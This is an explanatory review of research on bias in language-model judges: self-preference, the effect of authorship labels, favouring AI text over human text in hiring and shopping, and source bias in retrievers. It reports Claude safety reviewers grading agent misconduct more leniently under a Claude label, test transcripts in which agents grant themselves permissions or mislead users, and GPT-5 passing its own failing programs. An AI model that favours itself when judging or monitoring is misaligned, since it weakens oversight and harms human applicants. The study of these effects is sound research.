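The experiment also did not change the perplexity of any answer, so the cause could be something correlated with low perplexity, such as length. Judges often favor longer answers, and perplexity tends to fall as a text goes on because earlier words narrow down what can follow.

### What would separate familiarity from recognition

The simplest test is to compare a judge's ratings of its own text with its ratings of equally good text by others that has the same perplexity for the judge. If the judge still prefers its own text, familiar wording cannot be the whole cause. Wataoka and colleagues found no such preference in the four judges, which supports familiar wording as the explanation.

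However, a model might use low perplexity as a clue that it wrote a text, which is plausible given how few surprising tokens G. and Lindsey found in models' own text. Texts with equal perplexity would then seem equally likely to be the judge's own, so a judge that relied on recognition would also treat them alike.

A sharper test would use text that a judge finds predictable but does not label as its own. In G.'s persona study, Llama 3.1 70B predicted lines from Shakespeare with near certainty and correctly labeled them as not its own. Famous passages would make poor test material, though, because their quality and reputation would affect the score. A researcher could instead collect ordinary answers from other models, keep those with perplexity as low as that of the judge's own answers, and discard any that the judge labels as its own. If the judge still rates the remaining answers higher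 than people do, familiarity is raising the scores without recognition. If it no longer does, recognition is the better explanation.

### Sharing the judge's mistakes

A judge may also find an answer's content familiar. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) examined whether judges give higher scores to models that make the same mistakes they do.

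They needed a measure of similarity that does not simply reward accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option on a multiple-choice question when each samples its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Expected agreement is the level they would reach if their mistakes were unrelated. If each model gives the correct option an average probability of 0.6 and there are four options, the expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 / 3, or about 0.41. An observed agreement of 0.60 then gives a similarity of (0.60 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.32. A similarity of zero means that the models agree no more than would be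 expected from their accuracy alone.

The experiment used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Models answered each question twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. Goel and colleagues calculated similarity from the multiple-choice answers. Nine open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

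All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%). Some of the correlation arises because good models resemble good judges. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and was still significant for every judge. This control is imperfect because accuracy on multiple-choice questions may not match accuracy on the free-text answers that the judges marked.

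Self-preference probably comes from shared errors rather than from style or authorship. Without an answer key, a judge gives credit for wrong answers that match the ones it would give. Its own outputs contain more of these errors than any other model's, so self-preference is an extreme case of the same effect. Consistent with this, Roytburg and colleagues found that most judges lost their excess preference for their own wrong answers when the replacement reached the same wrong conclusion. Excluding a judge's own outputs from a leaderboard therefore does not make the judge neutral, because it may still favor models that make the same errors.

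### Labels on selections that contain no writing

Wording, beliefs and authorship are hard to separate in ordinary text because each model's answers differ in all three. In the story-ingredient experiment by Chae and colleagues, all ten models chose from the same 200 sentences, which removed the differences in wording. Without authorship labels, the judges showed no clear average preference for their own selections once the analysis accounted for quality, severity and differences between judges.

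Chae and colleagues argue that this result counts against familiarity as the cause. Each model had characteristic choices, so its own selections should have been the most familiar to it. GPT-5.5 was the most consistent. On average, 40% of the distinct sentences in two of its selections appeared in both, compared with 5% for random selections. However, the argument applies only weakly to the perplexity account, because every selection used sentences from the same list and Chae and colleagues did not measure how predictable each judge found them. A judge could have chosen a sentence as useful for a story without finding its wording predictable.

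Their second experiment tested authorship labels. They paired each judge's own selections with selections by other models, using only pairs in which the judge had scored both almost equally without labels. The average scores could differ by at most 0.25 points, and the scores on each of four criteria by at most one point. This gave 40 pairs per judge, or 400 in total.

The judge then scored each selection individually, labeled either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Each selection received both labels in separate runs, with three scores per label and 4,800 scores in total. The labels did not name any model. Chae and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, so a label that names a model can convey the model's reputation as well as authorship.

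| Who made the selection | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average score by about 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, and the true source made almost no difference. The label affected scores on all four criteria, from 0.29 points for coherence to 0.57 for how much the ingredients depended on one another. Since the judge read the same sentences under both labels, neither familiar wording nor shared beliefs can explain the change.

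All ten judges scored selections higher when they were labeled as the judge's own than when they were labeled as another model's, but the labels changed scores in different ways. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges raised the "own" selections and lowered the others. Claude Opus 4.7 raised the "own" selections by 0.28 points and left the others almost unchanged, while GPT-5.5 left the "own" selections unchanged and lowered the others by 0.34. The gap between labels was about 0.3 points for both judges, so this difference is visible only in comparison with the unlabeled scores.

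The direction of each shift is less certain than the gap between the two labels. The labeled prompt, unlike the unlabeled one, also included a statement that the selection's maker had considered these items the most useful for a story. That information might have moved the scores by itself, but it should matter less to the comparison between the two labels.

A judge's scores for unlabeled selections did not predict how labels would affect its scores. Grok 4.3 rated its own unlabeled selections 0.67 points lower than other models' on average, and the smaller of the two Qwen judges rated its own 0.90 points lower. Both still gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own, and the Qwen judge had the largest gap of the ten judges, at 0.65 points.

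Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with full-length research proposals, which are more natural material. The ten models wrote 90 proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, rewrote them all in a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but it lowered feasibility by 0.12. The label evidently doesn't just raise every score. Perhaps a judge that rates an idea as more original also tends to rate it as harder to carry out.

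### Labels in safety reviews

A label effect matters more when the judge is looking for misconduct. Anthropic uses Claude models to review transcripts of other Claude models, and was concerned that a reviewer might be lenient toward them because they are also Claude models. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's abilities and risks) describes a test for this leniency.

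A small, weaker Claude model produced transcripts of an AI agent at work. In some, the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. Each judge read a prompt that attributed the transcript either to Claude or to another company's leading model, then rated how safe the behavior was. The model that produced the transcripts was not among the judges, so no judge could recognize its own work.

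Claude Haiku 4.5 was more lenient when the prompt named Claude as the author, especially when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) also identified the model as Claude. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Sonnet 4.6 showed noticeable favoritism in three of the four versions of the test. For an early version of Mythos Preview, the difference was less than 0.1 points and not statistically significant.

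Later models have mostly shown close to zero bias. Anthropic's May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reported no measurable bias in any of the four versions, whereas Opus 4.7 had shown a small but significant bias. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, though it was only 0.1 points.

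Opus 4.7 also took part in the story experiment, where the label moved its scores by 0.3 points on a shorter scale. Labels matter less in Anthropic's test, perhaps because it is easier to agree on whether an agent broke a rule than on whether a set of story ingredients is original, which leaves less room for a label to sway the judge.

A low score on Anthropic's test shows that the label has little effect on a judge's decisions, but not that the judge is fair to its own unlabeled transcripts, because the test contains none. A judge might also treat an ambiguous action more leniently under a Claude label because it associates Claude models with safer behavior than their rivals. Judges from other companies might do the same, which Anthropic could check by giving them the same labels. Reminding Haiku 4.5 that it was Claude strengthened the effect, which suggests that reputation is not the only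 factor.

### Changing which model the judge is told it is

Researchers can also relabel the judge instead of the text. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found this method by accident. They gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "love" and "hate", and asked them to write one of two names after each, such as "GPT" or "Gemini". On the public website, GPT-4o favored itself over Gemini on 98% of the words. Through the programming interface that researchers normally use, it did so on 53%, which is about chance.

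The two versions appeared to differ in their system prompts. The website's prompt apparently tells the model it is ChatGPT, while the API adds no such statement. Without that statement, GPT-4o did not reliably identify itself. When Lehr and colleagues asked it which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0.

They then added one line to the system prompt stating which model was responding. GPT-4o sorted 94% of the words in GPT's favor against Gemini when the line identified it as ChatGPT, but only 0.2% when the line identified it as Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash shifted less, from 99% in Gemini's favor under its true identity to 56% when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT.

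Several controls tested whether the mere presence of a name caused the effect. The line "You are not ChatGPT" did not raise the preference for GPT and often raised it for the other model. The models also favored "Kingo", an invented AI model, when the prompt said they were Kingo, so the preference did not depend on anything they had learned about the name.

Sorting words is very different from grading, so Lehr and colleagues also asked the models to rate three things on a seven-point scale: a job applicant who praised one AI model and dismissed another, a security product built on one of the models, and the safety of a hospital chatbot that ran on one of them. The table gives GPT-4o's safety ratings for the chatbot.

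| Identity in the prompt | Chatbot runs on GPT | Chatbot runs on Gemini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.77 | 4.61 | +0.15 |
| Gemini | 4.57 | 5.12 | −0.55 |

Comparing the two rows separates two influences on GPT-4o's ratings. The two differences average −0.20, which means that GPT-4o rated the Gemini version somewhat safer, apart from the effect of the identity the prompt assigned to GPT-4o. That identity moved the difference by 0.35 in either direction from the average, enough to reverse the ranking, so the first row alone seems to show a slight preference for GPT.

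In 20 of 24 comparisons across all three tasks, the models rated the option that matched their assigned identity significantly higher. Most of the differences were less than a quarter of a point.

Lehr and colleagues conclude that language models have a deep-seated association between "self" and "good" and that role-playing does not explain the results. Their evidence against role-playing is weak. They added an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, which hardly changed the scores, but a model could follow an instruction to play Gemini and still fail to be neutral, much as it fails in other ways. The results establish that the preference follows the name in the prompt rather than the model that is running. The models tested were current in 2024 and 2025, and none was grading its own writing.

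If GPT-4o is the judge but has no system prompt and does not know its own name, it may not recognize the label "written by GPT-4o" as referring to itself. Chae and colleagues used the wording "your own selection", which works whether or not the judge knows its name.

### Running blind, true and false labels together

A test based on these experiments would have the judge score the same texts without labels, with true labels and with false labels. Suppose the judge scores one of its own texts and one by a rival, and a reference verdict has confirmed that the two are equally good. The numbers below are invented.

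| Condition | Judge's own text | Rival's text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 5.20 | 5.00 | +0.20 |
| True labels | 5.45 | 4.75 | +0.70 |
| False labels | 4.95 | 5.25 | −0.30 |

True labels alone would show a bias of 0.70 points but not its source, because the judge's own text has both its own wording and a favorable label. Adding false labels makes it possible to separate the two effects. The effect of the text is half the sum of the differences with true and false labels, (0.70 − 0.30) / 2 = 0.20. The effect of the label is half the gap between them, (0.70 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.50.

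Comparison with the unlabeled condition helps separate familiarity from recognition. The effect of the text is 0.20 points with or without labels. Familiarity or shared beliefs would produce this pattern, since a label does not make the wording less predictable or the claims less convincing. If the judge favored its unlabeled text only because it took the text to be its own, a label naming another author should remove that advantage. The differences would then be about +0.50 with true labels and −0.50 with false ones, and the effect of the text would drop to zero. This inference assumes that the judge believes the label, because a judge that recognizes its text despite a false label would produce the same pattern as one that responds to familiar wording.

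Chae and colleagues had all three conditions but could not make this comparison. They chose pairs in which the judge showed no preference without labels, so there was no advantage for a label to remove. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) swapped the labels, and GPT-4's preference for its own summaries reversed on one set of news articles but stayed almost as strong on the other.

The remedy depends on whether the labels or the wording have the larger effect. If a judge strongly favors text labeled as its own but shows no preference without labels, removing names and phrases such as "your previous answer" should solve most of the problem. Removing them is easy on a leaderboard but harder in self-revision, where the conversation shows the model that it wrote the draft, or when a coding agent reviews code with a stated author. If the judge still prefers its own text without labels, hiding the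 author will not remove that preference, and the tester has to change the text or the judge.

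## Comparing AI-written with human-written material

Most of the experiments so far compared one model's output with another's. Judges also choose between AI text and human text, for example when a shopping assistant compares product listings or an employer uses a model to screen résumés. A judge that favors AI text puts people who do their own writing at a disadvantage, even if it doesn't favor its own text over other models' text.

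### People as the comparison

A high win rate for AI text doesn't show that the model judging it is biased, because the AI text may be better. Product descriptions can't be checked against a correct answer, so researchers show people the same kinds of pairs without saying who wrote each text. If a model chooses the AI text in 80% of pairs and people choose it in 60%, the model's AI-over-human preference is the difference, 20 percentage points.

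This subtraction treats people's choices as correct. The gap overstates the model's bias if people dislike the tone of AI prose for reasons unrelated to the product, and understates it if polished prose sways people as well as models.

How often the model itself picks the AI text matters too, because it can pick that text more often than people do without favoring it. A judge that chooses at random picks the AI text half the time, so if people pick it 30% of the time, the gap is 20 points.

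### Products, papers and films

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test, in *AI–AI bias*. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products from an e-commerce site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 72B each wrote another description of every item. The same models then chose between the human version and an AI version, seeing each pair in both orders.

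The models worked from different material in each set. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features, leaving out the promotional language, and the models wrote from that list and the product's title. For papers, they read the full text without its abstract. The prompt asked for an abstract about as long as the human one, because the AI abstracts were otherwise two to three times as long. For films, the models received only the title and year, so their plot summaries may differ from the human ones in content as well as style.

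Each prompt called for a decision about the item rather than a judgment of the writing. An earlier version of the study, *AI AI Bias* by Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), gives the wording of two prompts. In one, the model had to choose which product to recommend to a client, even if the options were "more or less functionally identical". In the other, it had to choose which of two papers belonged in a literature review. For films, the model recommended one to buy. Both texts in a pair described the same item, so the model was choosing between two presentations of it.

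For the human comparison, 13 research assistants chose between human-written texts and texts by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 without knowing the source of each text. Six assistants judged each set. The table shows how often people and models chose the AI text.

| Item | AI writer | People | Models | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
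| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

The product result is the strongest. People usually preferred the human description, while every model usually chose the AI one. Żatuchin puts the gap between people and each judge at 26 to 59 points. The 26-point gap comes from a judge that chose GPT-3.5's descriptions 55% of the time, which is close to chance, so most of that gap reflects people's preference for the human text. The five models chose GPT-4's descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, which is too often to be explained by guessing.

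GPT-4's descriptions might have won because the prompt told it to make the product attractive to buyers. In the 2024 version of the study, Laurito and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked only for a product listing. Seven of that version's eight judges still chose GPT-4's text 79% to 96% of the time. The smallest judge, Qwen1.5-4B, chose it 56% of the time.

The gaps for papers and films are much smaller and may partly reflect how answers were counted. The research assistants could answer that they had no preference. The 2024 version counted these answers in the total, which lowered the share of choices for AI text, but it left out the models' unclear answers. Without the "no preference" answers, people's preference for GPT-3.5's abstracts would have been 53% instead of 46%, and for GPT-4's, 65% instead of 60%. If the 2025 figures follow the same rule, leaving these answers out could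 remove most of the 11-point gap for GPT-3.5's abstracts, but it would hardly affect the product result.

The experiment also doesn't measure how much such a bias would harm a buyer. When two descriptions refer to the same product, choosing the one with the more appealing style does no harm. Real listings differ in price and features, and a model might use style only to break ties. One could test this by pairing an AI description of a slightly worse product with a human description of a better one, then widening the difference in quality until the model changed its choice.

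### The dispute over the human texts and judges

The journal published a critical letter about the study, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* by Yu (2025). Yu questioned whether the models were responding to authorship, since the prompt didn't identify the author, and suggested they might favor certain features of style instead. Yu also suggested that some of the human texts, especially amateur or crowdsourced ones, might be less polished, in which case part of the preference would reflect a real difference in quality. Yu called for expert-written texts and more diverse human judges.

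Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al.*, answered that two of the three sets were typically written by experts, since sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and researchers put considerable effort into their abstracts. The film summaries came from Wikipedia, where volunteers write text that other sites often reuse. They also pointed out that, because AI text might be better, they had defined the bias as the amount by which the models' preference for it exceeds people's.

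Nobody measured the skill of the people who wrote the 109 human product descriptions, but the research assistants preferred those descriptions to the AI ones, so poor human writing can't explain the models' preference for the AI ones. It could explain some of the models' preference for AI abstracts and film summaries, since people also chose the AI text more than half the time in three of the four comparisons of abstracts and summaries.

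Kulveit and colleagues largely accepted the point about authorship. They wrote that the models may be responding to a characteristic AI style, which creates a halo effect and makes the item described look better. They argued that this is still an error, because the style of a description is poor evidence about the item, and that it harms human writers in the same way.

Yu also asked whether a preference for effective communication should count as prejudice. Kulveit and colleagues replied that "effective" has no clear meaning here unless people are the audience. If AI text is merely more effective at persuading other AI systems, that is the risk they set out to study. This reply is convincing for shopping, where the model acts for a person who would have preferred the other description, but less so for papers, where a clear abstract may be a sign of a clear paper.

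Both sides agreed that the study needs more human judges. Six research assistants per set are a small sample, and they may not choose as shoppers or specialists would. The product gap is large enough that a different group of people would probably shrink it without removing it, but a gap of 11 or 12 points might disappear.

### A shared taste

Laurito and colleagues had every model judge every other model's descriptions, so their data can be used to test whether a model favors its own text or AI text in general. Their paper did not focus on that comparison, but Żatuchin's 2026 reanalysis did, using the counts in the study's public repository. The reanalysis covers 21,828 valid choices and reproduces the published results for all 75 combinations of writer, judge and type of item.

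Żatuchin used the square design to estimate the own-model premium for each set and for all three together.

| Item | Own-model premium in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 1.3 | −2.6 to 5.3 |
| Papers | −1.0 | −4.6 to 2.7 |
| Films | 5.4 | −1.3 to 12.1 |
| All three | 1.9 | −0.8 to 4.6 |

None of these premiums differs significantly from zero. A model favored its own descriptions more than the other judges did in only 4 of 15 cases. For products, all five models chose GPT-4's text at least 41 points more often than people did, a gap roughly ten times as large as the largest own-model premium consistent with these data.

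These results also bear on the 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5's news summaries above those of freelance writers. GPT-4 may have favored them because they came from another OpenAI model. Here, models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba also preferred GPT-4's text, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose each other's text slightly less often than the pattern for the other models would predict. But with only one pair of models from the same company, the data provide little evidence about whether models favor text from others in their family.

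The reanalysis can't rule out a small premium. The three sets together had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points, but could easily have missed one under about 4 points. The film data are also too noisy to exclude a larger one. In three runs of the same comparison, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time, and the number of unclear answers rose from 22 to 142 out of 500. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and each set used only one prompt to ask for a choice.

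Żatuchin declares a business interest in the question. Rankfor.AI, Żatuchin's company, sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and its clients would benefit from knowing whether one style of text appeals to every model. The underlying counts come from another team and are public, so others can check the calculation.

### Résumés

In the 2026 version of *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang test whether models prefer their own writing in job applications. They took 2,245 résumés that people had posted on a résumé-building site before language models were common. Nine models were each given the résumés without their opening summaries and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words for each. Each model was then given its own summary and the human one, without the rest of the résumé, and had to choose which candidate's résumé was stronger.

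Bias is the share of pairs in which the model chose its own summary minus the share in which it chose the human one. A bias of 82% means that the model chose its own 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time. Before any adjustment for quality, eight of the nine models, all except Llama 3.2 1B, had a bias between 26% and 98%.

To adjust for quality, Xu and colleagues used a regression that predicts which summary in a pair the judge will choose. It includes measures of each summary's length, vocabulary, tone and grammar, along with its similarity to the rest of the résumé. An additional term, β, captures the advantage that remains for the judge's own summary. The adjusted bias is

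e^β / (1 + e^β) − 1 / (1 + e^β)

For GPT-4o, β is 2.305, which gives 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82. The adjusted bias was between 67% and 82% for the larger models, including GPT-4-turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. It was 28% for Mistral 7B and 12% for Llama 3.2 3B. An earlier abstract, which the blog Marginal Revolution quoted in *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), gave the upper range as 68% to 88%.

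These controls are a weak substitute for measuring quality, because counting pronouns and long words doesn't show whether a summary makes a good case for the candidate. The regression also has few exceptions to fit when a model nearly always chooses its own text. With an unadjusted bias of 98%, a model chooses the human summary in only about 22 of the 2,245 pairs.

A larger problem is that the two summaries often contain different information. In one of the study's examples, the human-written summary describes the applicant's attitude and the kind of job they want. GPT-4o's version lists a university degree, two languages and several past jobs, all taken from the rest of the résumé. An employer would see those facts either way, but the judge saw only the summaries, so it could reasonably conclude that the candidate in GPT-4o's version was stronger.

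A second experiment largely removes this problem. The models revised the human summary to make it clearer, with instructions not to add or remove facts. Applying the formula to the coefficients from this experiment gives an adjusted bias of 47% to 69% for the six models whose bias had been 67% to 82%. Extra information therefore probably accounts for some of the original preference but not most of it. However, the prompt asked for better wording, so the revised summaries may have been better than the originals.

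Xu and colleagues recruited 18 people online and assigned three to each of six comparisons, with each person judging 30 pairs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even where these people preferred the human-written one. This is evidence of real bias, but each model's comparison with human text is based on at most 90 human judgments.

In Xu and colleagues' hiring study, comparisons between models suggest that the effect they call self-preference is mostly a preference for AI text over human text. With statistical controls for quality, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12% and over Llama 3.3 70B's by 15.5%. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and Llama 3.3 70B showed no clear preference. When human verdicts replaced the statistical controls, Llama 3.3 70B favored its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 13%, and neither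 of the other two models showed significant self-preference. All these effects are far smaller than the bias against human text, which fits the shared taste that Żatuchin found. The match isn't conclusive, because no judge in the hiring study compared another model's summary with a human one.

### From summaries to hiring

Xu and colleagues also simulated hiring for 24 occupations, with 30 runs for each. Each run included five candidates, who each had two summaries, one written by a human and one by the judge. The judge had to choose four of the ten entries. If authorship made no difference, two of the four would be AI-written on average.

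AI-written summaries were 23% to 60% more likely than human-written ones to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture. The study's wording leaves the size of this effect unclear. If 60% means that AI-written summaries were 1.6 times as likely to be shortlisted, they took about 2.5 of the four shortlist places. If it means the difference between the two groups' shares of the places, which is closer to how the study uses "more likely" elsewhere, they took 3.2.

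The simulation improves on the paired comparisons in one respect. The pool contained five different people, so the judge could have chosen on qualifications, and authorship still affected the result. But several features limit what it can show about real hiring:

- The judge saw only the short summaries, so it could not weigh work history or education that a summary omitted.
- The prompt asked for the best fit for "the role" but included no job description.
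- Every AI-written summary came from the judge itself. The simulation can't show whether an applicant gains more by using the employer's model than by using a different one.
- Half the entries were AI-written, and each competed with a human version from the same candidate. In a real pool where most applicants used AI, there would be fewer human-written summaries to displace.

The simulation therefore suggests that a company that has one of these models rank candidates from short summaries would probably disadvantage those who wrote their own summaries. It can't be used to estimate how many people lose interviews this way. To estimate that, a researcher could send employers' actual screening systems complete applications that differ only in who wrote the summary.

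The hiring study also tried two simple remedies. One was an instruction to the judge to focus on the quality of the content and not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the summary. The other combined the judge's vote with those of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which had shown little bias after adjustment.

| Judge | Original bias | With the instruction | With majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
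| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The instruction helped Llama 3.3 70B a lot and the other two much less. Xu and colleagues present it as a way to disrupt self-recognition, but they did not test whether the judges recognized their own summaries. The instruction could have worked by making the judge give less weight to style.

Voting looks more effective, but much of its effect may come from adding noise. Suppose the judge chooses its own summary with probability p and the other two voters flip coins. The judge's own summary then wins with probability

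0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

This halves the bias, whatever its original size. GPT-4o's would fall from 82% to 41% and DeepSeek-V3's from 72% to 36%. The actual reductions were somewhat larger, but two small models that can barely tell good summaries from bad ones would produce most of that reduction, and would also overturn a quarter of the main judge's correct decisions. An employer would need to check that voting improves agreement with human recruiters as well as reducing the bias.

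### Search engines

AI-written text may gain an advantage before any judge evaluates it. Many search systems use a *dense retriever*, a model that turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by how closely their numbers match the query's. In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that these retrievers rank AI-written passages above human-written passages with the same meaning, and called this *source bias*.

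Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, traced the bias to one stage of training. They used two collections, one of scientific abstracts and one of encyclopedia-style passages, each with a Llama 2 rewrite of every passage. They scored how well each retriever ranked the relevant human and AI passages, then expressed the difference as a percentage of the average of the two scores. A positive number means the retriever favored human text.

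Retrievers that had not yet been trained on people's relevance judgments showed no consistent preference. One of them, Contriever, scored +19.9 on the scientific collection and +17.7 on the other, based on the top-ranked passage. After training on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with passages that people marked as relevant, it scored −25.5 and −22.6.

In Xion and Nejdl's experiments, retrievers trained on MS MARCO favored AI text in their top result in seven of eight combinations of retriever and collection. In three of the eight, however, training had weakened an even stronger preference for AI text or reversed it. The shift toward AI text was therefore less consistent than Xion and Nejdl conclude. Training on MS MARCO seems to replace widely varying preferences with fairly similar ones.

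The training text also matters. Contriever scored +96.4 on the second collection after training on the human version, but −49.7 after training on Llama 2's version of the same passages. Familiarity with particular passages may explain some of this difference, because the test searched the same collection. Still, the result suggests that retrievers could favor AI text more strongly as developers train them on AI-written web pages.

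In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why training on MS MARCO would favor AI text even though the dataset consists largely of human text. The passages that people marked as relevant tend to have more predictable wording and slightly more specific vocabulary than the rest of the collection. AI-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to use these features as signs of relevance will also rank AI text higher.

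Huang and colleagues tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five trained mainly on relevance judgments favored AI text in every collection, while the others varied. Lengthening the AI passages did not reverse the preference. The researchers also compared the retrievers' numerical representations of passages. The average difference between relevant and other passages pointed in a similar direction to the difference between AI and human passages, as their explanation predicts.

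Predictable wording can explain only a small part of why retrievers favor AI text. Across about 58 million query-passage pairs, the correlation between a passage's perplexity and its score was between −0.02 and −0.03. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the retriever's own internal representations and found that the more predictable version of a passage received the higher score only about half the time. The retrievers must be using other features that relevant passages and AI text share.

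These retrievers are far smaller than judge models, and they score relevance instead of quality, so the explanation may not apply to judges. But chat models also learn from people's judgments, and the answers that people rate highly could likewise share features with AI text. Researchers could test this on an open model by having it judge the same pairs of human and AI text before and after it trains on human ratings.

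## Reducing the bias

A remedy for self-preference can make a judge worse. A judge that always voted against itself would have no unearned self-preference, but it would also reject its own answers even when they were better. A tester should have the judge compare the same pairs of answers before and after the remedy. The remedy works if the judge no longer picks its own worse answers more often than it picks other models' worse answers, and still picks its own answers when they are better.

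### Use a checkable outcome where one exists

An evaluation doesn't need a judge if a program or an answer key can determine which output is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues used answer keys and code tests to check their judges' verdicts, but a developer can use them instead of a judge. For example, GPT-5's tendency to pass its own failing programs would not matter if the developer ran the tests.

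Checks take work to write, and they cover only what someone thought to check. A program can pass every test and still be unreadable, or fail on an input that nobody tried. Someone should read a random sample of the outputs that pass, because any that a careful reader would reject show that the checks have missed something.

Many tasks are only partly checkable. As Chen, Wei and colleagues point out, grading a persuasive essay involves verifying its factual claims as well as judging its style. Checking the facts separately leaves the judge with less to decide.

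They also recommend testing how well a model performs a task before letting it judge that task, because models that do a task well tend to judge it well. A system that covers many subjects could send each question to the best model for that subject. This advice is hard to follow on a leaderboard, where the best model is usually also a competitor.

### Remove labels, then disguise the style

Removing authorship labels takes almost no effort. The tester deletes model names, phrases such as "your previous answer", and any sentence in which an answer names its own developer. This can matter a lot, since labels alone changed every judge's scores in the story-ingredient experiment by Chae and colleagues. Telling the judge to ignore authorship works less well. In the hiring study, it helped one judge much more than the other two. If the judge still favors its own text without labels, the tester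 can then try changing the text.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested how small a change to a judge's answer is enough to reduce the bias. Models read passages of about 4,200 words, answered a multiple-choice question about each, and gave a short reason. A judge then compared its own answer with another model's. Mahbub and Feng kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct and the verdict stayed the same when the answers were swapped. To disguise the judge's answer, they had Llama 3.3 70B, which was not a judge, replace two of the answer's words with synonyms.

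The five main judges, including DeepSeek-V3 and two Llama 4 models, became less likely to choose their own wrong answers. The table gives results for four more judges.

| Judge | Chose its own wrong answer, before | After | Recognized its own answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 73% | 66% | 8% | 7% |
| Kimi K2 | 71% | 68% | 67% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72% | 69% | 76% | 73% |
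| GLM-4.5-Air | 39% | 36% | 46% | 43% |

The gains are real but small, and three of these judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Mahbub and Feng attribute the gains to weaker self-recognition, but Mistral Small doesn't fit that explanation well. It almost always identified the other model's answer as its own, yet it had the strongest self-preference and the largest improvement.

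Mahbub and Feng checked whether the swaps had made the answers slightly worse by having 30 people compare the original and altered versions of 500 answers, and found no difference in quality. Judges with no answer of their own in the pair also reacted much less to the swaps. But the swaps lowered the overall accuracy of three of the nine judges, because they made those judges reject some of their own correct answers. DeepSeek-V3 lost 2.8 points and Llama 4 Maverick lost 1.1. Both were among the strongest judges, and strong judges had shown the most unearned self-preference.

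Roytburg and colleagues later rechecked three of the main judges using their baseline of other models' wrong answers. Only Llama 4 Scout favored its own wrong answers more than those of other models. Llama 3.1 8B favored its own less than the others', yet its overall accuracy rose by 5.4 points after the synonym swap, the most of any judge. That gain probably did not come from removing favoritism, because a weak model's own answer is often the wrong one, and anything that makes the judge less likely to choose it will raise accuracy.

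To disguise code, Mahbub and Feng had Qwen3-Coder-480B rewrite the judge's programs in a different programming style, and they discarded the 2% whose output changed on the tests. When its own program was the wrong one, Llama 3.3 70B chose the correct program 48% of the time on average across six rivals, up from 32% without the disguise. Llama 3.1 70B improved from 25% to 30%. Some of these averages are based on very few programs. A developer who has tests doesn't need a judge to find the correct program, so this disguise is mainly useful for judging qualities that tests miss.

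### Why a full paraphrase can backfire

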